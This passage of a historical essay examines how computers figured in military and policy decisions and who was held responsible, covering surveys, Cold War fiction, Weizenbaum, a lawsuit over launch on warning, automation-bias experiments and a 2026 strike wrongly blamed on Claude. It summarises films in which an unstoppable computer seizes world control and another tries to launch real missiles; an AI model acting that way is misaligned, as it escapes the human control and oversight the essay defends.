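Noble and O'Connor (1986) give more detailed figures in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*. In April 1984 they collected 271 usable responses from people trying out a new computer catalog at the same university's library. Fifteen of the questions were about computers in general, many of them taken from Lee. Respondents rejected the statement that computers "can make important decisions better than people" more firmly than any other. Their average answer was 5.8 on what was apparently a seven-point scale, where low numbers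 meant agreement.

The researchers then looked for groups of answers that went together and found one group that expressed distrust and another that expressed enthusiasm. Agreement that computers make better decisions correlated with both, at about 0.32 each, so people who believed in machine judgment were slightly more likely than others both to distrust computers and to be enthusiastic about them. Almost all respondents, 95.6 percent, accepted the library's catalog, whatever they thought of computers in general. The respondents chose to answer questions at a library terminal, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

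These surveys do not show whether the famous Cold War stories influenced anyone, because none of the reported questions were about them. The dates also suggest that belief in machine judgment may have helped create the stories. Reporters called computers brains in 1946, ten years before Anders published his account of MacArthur. Readers who already thought of computers as brains had less reason to doubt that one had overruled him.

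### Fiction

Fiction writers were often more careful than the people who passed on supposedly true stories. In *Dystopian Visions*, Freedman (2024) describes Isaac Asimov's 1961 story "The Machine That Won the War", in which everybody credits a giant computer, Multivac, with Earth's victory over an alien enemy. Then the three men in charge confess to one another. One distrusted the data he was supposed to put in. Another distrusted the results and adjusted them. The third, who made the decisions, ignored the computer and tossed a coin.

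Months earlier, George Kistiakowsky had told Eisenhower in secret that the staff writing the nuclear war plan had replaced some computer results with their own judgment. Asimov could hardly have known this, but he had guessed how an organization can get a reputation for obeying a computer. In his story, each man assumes that the others relied on the machine.

In the film *Fail-Safe* (1964), an electronic fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow, and the president cannot call them back in time. The danger comes from a false message rather than a computer's judgment about the war, as in the BOMARC fault that turned noise on a telephone line into a firing command. The film ends with a notice that, according to the Defense Department and the Air Force, safeguards would prevent such an accident.

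In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can switch off, so that fear and anger cannot affect the decision. The computer then takes over the world. Its intelligence is fictional, but it has power only because officials gave up the chance to refuse its output. Anders's officials supposedly promised something similar. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a review of such stories, found that writers were less concerned with stating fears than with reminding readers that people were responsible for decisions.

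*WarGames* (1983) had the clearest effect on policy. In the film, the military gives a computer control of its missiles after some launch crews fail to fire in a test. A teenager looking for video games connects to it by telephone and starts a simulated nuclear war, which appears on NORAD's screens as a real attack. The computer then tries to launch real missiles, and stops only after simulating every possible war and finding no winner.

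According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and, a few days later, asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. About a week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting government communications and computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

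Unlike the surveys, this chain of events shows a particular person who saw a story, asked a question because of it, and later acted. The film was only part of the cause, though. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had led a Pentagon panel on computer security that reported in 1970, so the film brought an old expert warning to a president who had not heard it. Reagan had asked about the teenager breaking in by telephone, and the directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, not with how much authority to give a computer.

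### Exaggerated machines or real authority?

One reading of these stories is that their tellers exaggerated the machines' role and left out the officials. The MacArthur story, for example, credits a computer with Truman's decision, so a listener who believes it has no reason to ask about Truman's argument with MacArthur over limited war. Baranowsky treated the officers at the SAGE consoles similarly. Wiener's reply to Dubarle also supports this reading, because he thought fear of the machine itself distracted people from those who would use it.

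The other reading is that the stories were false in detail but right about the authority officials gave to numbers. The joke in which a computer reports "You won in 1964" never happened as told, but American officials tried to construct a single victory index, and the Accelerated Pacification Campaign used a hamlet's grade to define success. Wiener also supports this reading, since he described a way of governing by mechanical technique that needed no computer. With the body count, for example, headquarters could have added up the radioed numbers by hand, and officers would still have competed to report high ones.

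But numbers had less authority than this reading suggests. The body count did not get Westmoreland all the troops he wanted, officials escalated the war after the Sigma game had predicted failure, and pilots never attacked most of the targets that Task Force Alpha reported. Figures were most persuasive when they supported what officials already wanted, or when nobody had time to check them.

The two readings also suit different stories. People who believe that a computer overruled MacArthur will look for the machine that advised Truman, which did not exist, while those who understand the Vietnam joke will ask who defined winning for the computer.

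## Who was held responsible when a computer was part of the decision?

Somebody had to define winning for the computer, and Congress or a court could ask that person to explain the definition. Günther Anders and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, both thought computers made it easier to avoid such questions. Both illustrated this with war stories that were partly or wholly false, so it matters how much each argument depends on them.

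### Washing one's hands

Anders returned to computers in his 1956 book's last essay, on the atomic bomb. He thought modern weapons do more harm than their users can imagine, so the users cannot feel responsible in proportion to what they do. In his view, they therefore build "oracle machines" to take the responsibility off them.

In the passage that Maschewski and Nosthoff quote, he says a computer suits this purpose because it stands for science, science stands for progress, and people treat progress as moral under all circumstances. The computer also replaces the question of whether an attack is right with whether it is correct, as a chess move is correct, and a correct answer seems to need no further defense. He writes that a mechanical "response" has replaced responsibility, and that the person beside the machine, half grateful and half triumphant, disclaims any guilt.

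The last image recalls Pontius Pilate, who was still responsible after washing his hands. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, an essay that applies Anders's ideas to current AI, stresses that Anders always holds humans responsible. In 1964 he wrote an open letter to the son of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. It describes mass murder that was carried out like factory production, without the need for computers and with the complicity or ignorance of many people.

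The MacArthur story was the only identifiable case Anders gave of officials handing a decision to a machine. Without it, there is little evidence that people build computers to escape responsibility. The Air Force wanted SEAC because its planning took too long, and SAGE because clerks could not track aircraft fast enough. People seldom write down that they want to shift blame, but the need for speed is enough to explain both cases.

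A weaker claim still holds, that people who already have a computer will use it as an excuse. General Power's staff stressed machine calculation when they briefed Kistiakowsky on the nuclear war plan, although officers had redone some of the results using their own judgment. Admiral Moorer's remark about the Cambodia records may be another example. But an excuse works only if other people accept it. The senators investigating Cambodia looked beyond the computers, and the Pentagon had to name the officials behind the raids.

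### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum was known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he made two separate arguments about responsibility.

Large programs make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision. Teams write them over many years, with each programmer knowing only a part, and later programmers patch them after the original ones have left. Eventually nobody can say which rules produced a given result. Officials who rely on the program then cannot explain their decision, and each programmer can truthfully say that he wrote only a fragment.

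Weizenbaum's second argument would apply even to a program that everyone understood. He wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" leaves open whether computers might one day become wise, but elsewhere he went further. The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask this about a judge or a psychiatrist, because he believed their judgments should come from someone who has lived a human life.

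Joseph Weizenbaum's examples from the Vietnam War were poor. He wrote that officers who had no idea how their computers worked had in effect let the computers choose which hamlets to bomb. The hamlet ratings do not support this, since most of the headquarters that received the printouts in 1967 made little use of them. He also wrote that someone had "fixed" the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports from Cambodia into false ones, but people like Major Knight had falsified the reports before the computers received them.

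The LULEJIAN and ATLAS models are better examples of incomprehensible programs, though. Only one analyst could have explained how LULEJIAN arrived at its figure for reserve tanks, and the builders and users of ATLAS took years to notice that air support had no effect on who won in the model. These cases support the first half of Weizenbaum's argument, that officials may rely on results nobody can explain.

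Officials could still be held responsible when a computer failed. Experts never found out why the circuit at NORAD failed in 1980, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown still had to account for the false alarms to President Carter. Ministers and generals routinely answer for work they do not understand in detail. But when nobody knows why a computer failed, they cannot explain the mistake or be sure of preventing the next one.

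In *Schlecht gealtert*, a critical rereading of the book, the historian Sarasin (2022) objects that people use many tools without understanding them and do not surrender their reason by doing so. That is true of a car, because a driver who knows nothing about engines can see whether the car has arrived. But a general cannot test a computed war plan until there is a war, so he depends much more on someone being able to explain it.

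Sarasin also recalls a review by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who thought the dangers lay in global structures of power and that moral appeals to scientists distracted from them. The Cambodia affair fits Lem's view better than Weizenbaum's. Nixon wanted the bombing kept secret, and clerks with typewriters could have falsified the records just as well.

Weizenbaum's second argument does not depend on any story from Vietnam, and historical evidence cannot settle the disagreement over it. An opponent can reply that defendants mainly want fair sentences, so a machine that gave fairer sentences than a tired judge would serve them better. Weizenbaum would answer that a judge who passes sentence is also telling another person something and must take responsibility for it.

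### Johnson v. Weinberger

On February 29, 1984, Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London who lived in California, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger. He asked the court to declare launch on warning, which relied on computers, unconstitutional in peacetime. He decided to act when the United States deployed cruise missiles in his hometown. He represented himself, with advice from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

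Neumann (1985), in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an e-mail digest, included the main count of the complaint. Johnson defined the policy as any procedures that might launch nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall, on an electronic warning and before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. He then argued:

1. The time to respond is too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgment.
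2. The system is therefore "essentially autonomous", and a computer-related error could well start a war by accident.
3. That likelihood takes away much of Congress's power to declare war and of the president's ability to command the armed forces.

A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which obliges members to settle disputes without endangering peace.

The district court dismissed the case on July 18, 1984, as a "political question". Under this doctrine, judges stay out of matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president, or for which they have no workable legal standard. Johnson appealed, and in the transcript of the Ninth Circuit hearing, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), three judges test the argument from several sides.

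Johnson's attorney, Claudia Brisson, said that Congress could remove one of his two constitutional objections by approving launch on warning, but could not remove the other, which was that the president would be delegating his own discretion to a computer.

One judge then gave the clearest statement of the theory. If a computer could order a strike, then by building the system the president would already have decided, without Congress, to fight a nuclear war if certain things happened. The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that Congress had approved by paying for the research and equipment. The judge answered that voting money is not the same as approving a policy. Penrose conceded that in a proper case courts could decide whether a president was waging war unlawfully, but he said this wasn't one, even if launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the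 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

Another line of questioning went against Johnson. A judge imagined foreign bombers over Pearl Harbor in about 1940 and asked whether the president would have to wait for Congress before sending up fighters. Penrose said no, and few people would disagree. But unlike the missiles in Johnson's complaint, fighters have pilots who can look at the bombers before they shoot, and their commander can call them back.

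Johnson's case was weaker on the facts. Asked whether the capability existed at that moment, Brisson first said that it did, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". Johnson did not plan to question military witnesses about their orders at that stage. The case had been dismissed, so the judges had to accept his factual claims as true on appeal, and the government never had to say how much choice a president would have.

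A real warning would have left a president only a few minutes, which supports Johnson's first step. But the president still had to give the order, so "essentially autonomous" was an overstatement. Johnson's written argument also relied on computers making mistakes. Science for the People's critique *Launch On Warning* complained that many opponents of the policy concentrated on technical fallibility when the issue was also political. If computers were perfectly reliable, Johnson's third step would fail, but Brisson's objection to delegation would still stand.

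The appeal failed, and so did a later suit. Judge Beezer wrote the opinion in the second appeal, which Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* dates to June 27, 1988. No court ruled on whether launch on warning was lawful, so responsibility for the policy stayed with Congress and the president, who had never openly debated a declaration of war by computer.

Engineers were asking similar questions about their own responsibility. In the same issue of Neumann's digest, Art Smith asked who would take the blame if a medical program gave a doctor bad advice. Smith thought nobody would use such a program if the doctor were blamed, or write one if the author were. Martin Moore, who had written most of the software for the central computer that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, expected that some system would eventually have life-and-death power over the whole planet. He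 thought software engineers had a duty to make it reliable, and feared that if the best of them refused, second-rate people would build it. Weizenbaum gave the opposite advice, although both men held the builders responsible.

### "A computer can never be held accountable"

The best-known statement on the subject comes from a photograph of a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. The page reads that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

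The programmer Simon Willison traced the photograph in a 2025 blog post named after the saying. It seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted it and later explained that it came from 1979 internal training. The page had been among the user's father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's archives, but they could not find a copy. Apparently branch offices often produced material that nobody archived.

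The only evidence for the saying's origin is one photograph and one family's account. The account is plausible, and IBM's failure to find a copy of the page means little if branch offices kept their own papers. But no second copy has turned up, and even a genuine page would show only what one instructor taught, not that the saying was IBM policy.

The reasoning also depends on an unstated assumption that whoever makes a decision must be someone others can question and, if necessary, punish. Most people would probably accept that, but an organization can technically obey the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The saying doesn't address whether that employee could have refused or would be the right person to punish.

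### The person nearest the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer that told them when to act. When the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students who had its help responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer told students to act but the gauges showed that they shouldn't, they followed the computer about 65 percent of the time.

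Borenstein had warned of this at the 1987 NATO workshop. He worried about help systems that would train operators to ask the computer what to do and then do it. An operator with seconds left might press "HELP" and read a recommendation to push the red button. When a civilian at the workshop dismissed one of his concerns as too improbable to discuss, the military officers took Borenstein's side.

More recent experiments are closer to the decision he had in mind. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people to act as drone operators. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer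 before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer about 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

If someone is right 70 percent of the time alone, the robot disagrees half the time, and the person gives in to two-thirds of those disagreements, one-third of all answers will change. About 23 right answers in every 100 will become wrong and only 10 wrong ones will become right, so accuracy will fall to about 57 percent.

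The participants were students and online volunteers with no lives at stake, and they could check the robot only against a fading memory. People can reasonably defer to a second opinion they think is competent. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were trained and could see data directly from the sensors. Still, the students in the 1999 experiment also had a reliable second source and often ignored it.

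Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect leveled off among people who knew more.

If an operator follows the machine and the result is a disaster, the operator may well get the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone." In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technical system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

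One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and many accounts blamed the accident on their error. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had to take over.

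Edmond Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2020 study of how people judge crashes in which a human and an automated car share control. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the human.

The crumple zone idea has a weakness, because operators sometimes make bad mistakes. One of the Air France pilots kept pulling the nose up while the airplane was stalling. Calling someone a crumple zone requires showing that the person had little control, not just that a machine was also at fault. Stanislav Petrov, who thought officials wanted a scapegoat after the false alarm of 1983, comes close to fitting the description, even though he correctly judged the alarm to be false.

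Elish's cases suggest that when a computer is involved, whoever was nearest often gets the blame. This can suit the people higher up just as well as no one being blamed, which is what Anders and Weizenbaum expected.

### Human control in 2024 and 2026

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Computer says war*, the introduction to a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, lists the emerging link between AI and nuclear weapons as one of four factors that will affect such decisions.

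The statement matters as a public commitment by two nuclear powers, but it does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. The American warning system of 1980 would have satisfied it, since only the president could order a launch, and so would the bunker where Petrov worked. The statement does not address Johnson's complaint, because the two governments did not promise any minimum amount of time or independent information.

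On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a conventional missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials reported more than 150 dead, most of them children. Within days, commentators asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had chosen the school, and members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the role of AI. Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarreled in public over limits on the military's use of Claude, which probably encouraged the suspicion.

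The targeting software was the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence records on a map, flags possible targets, and moves the ones people select through the steps toward a strike. Language models helped users search and summarize documents. According to March press reports on the military's preliminary inquiry, the error came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign and approved its strikes, had used data that still listed the building as part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base, though the building had been a school for about a decade.

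Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian's *AI Got the Blame for the Iran School Bombing* (2026) that talk about a chatbot had hidden what went wrong. In his account, people had failed to update a database, and others had built a targeting process fast enough to make that failure deadly. He placed the strike in a history of American efforts to speed up targeting dating back to Vietnam.

The software did play some part in the error because it sped up the process. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of these targets in advance, so officers had longer than that to check them, but a faster process also lets more old mistakes lead to strikes. Recent satellite pictures would have shown the school. Somebody was responsible for keeping that entry up to date, and somebody else for checking it before the launch, and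 neither responsibility had anything to do with Claude's abilities.
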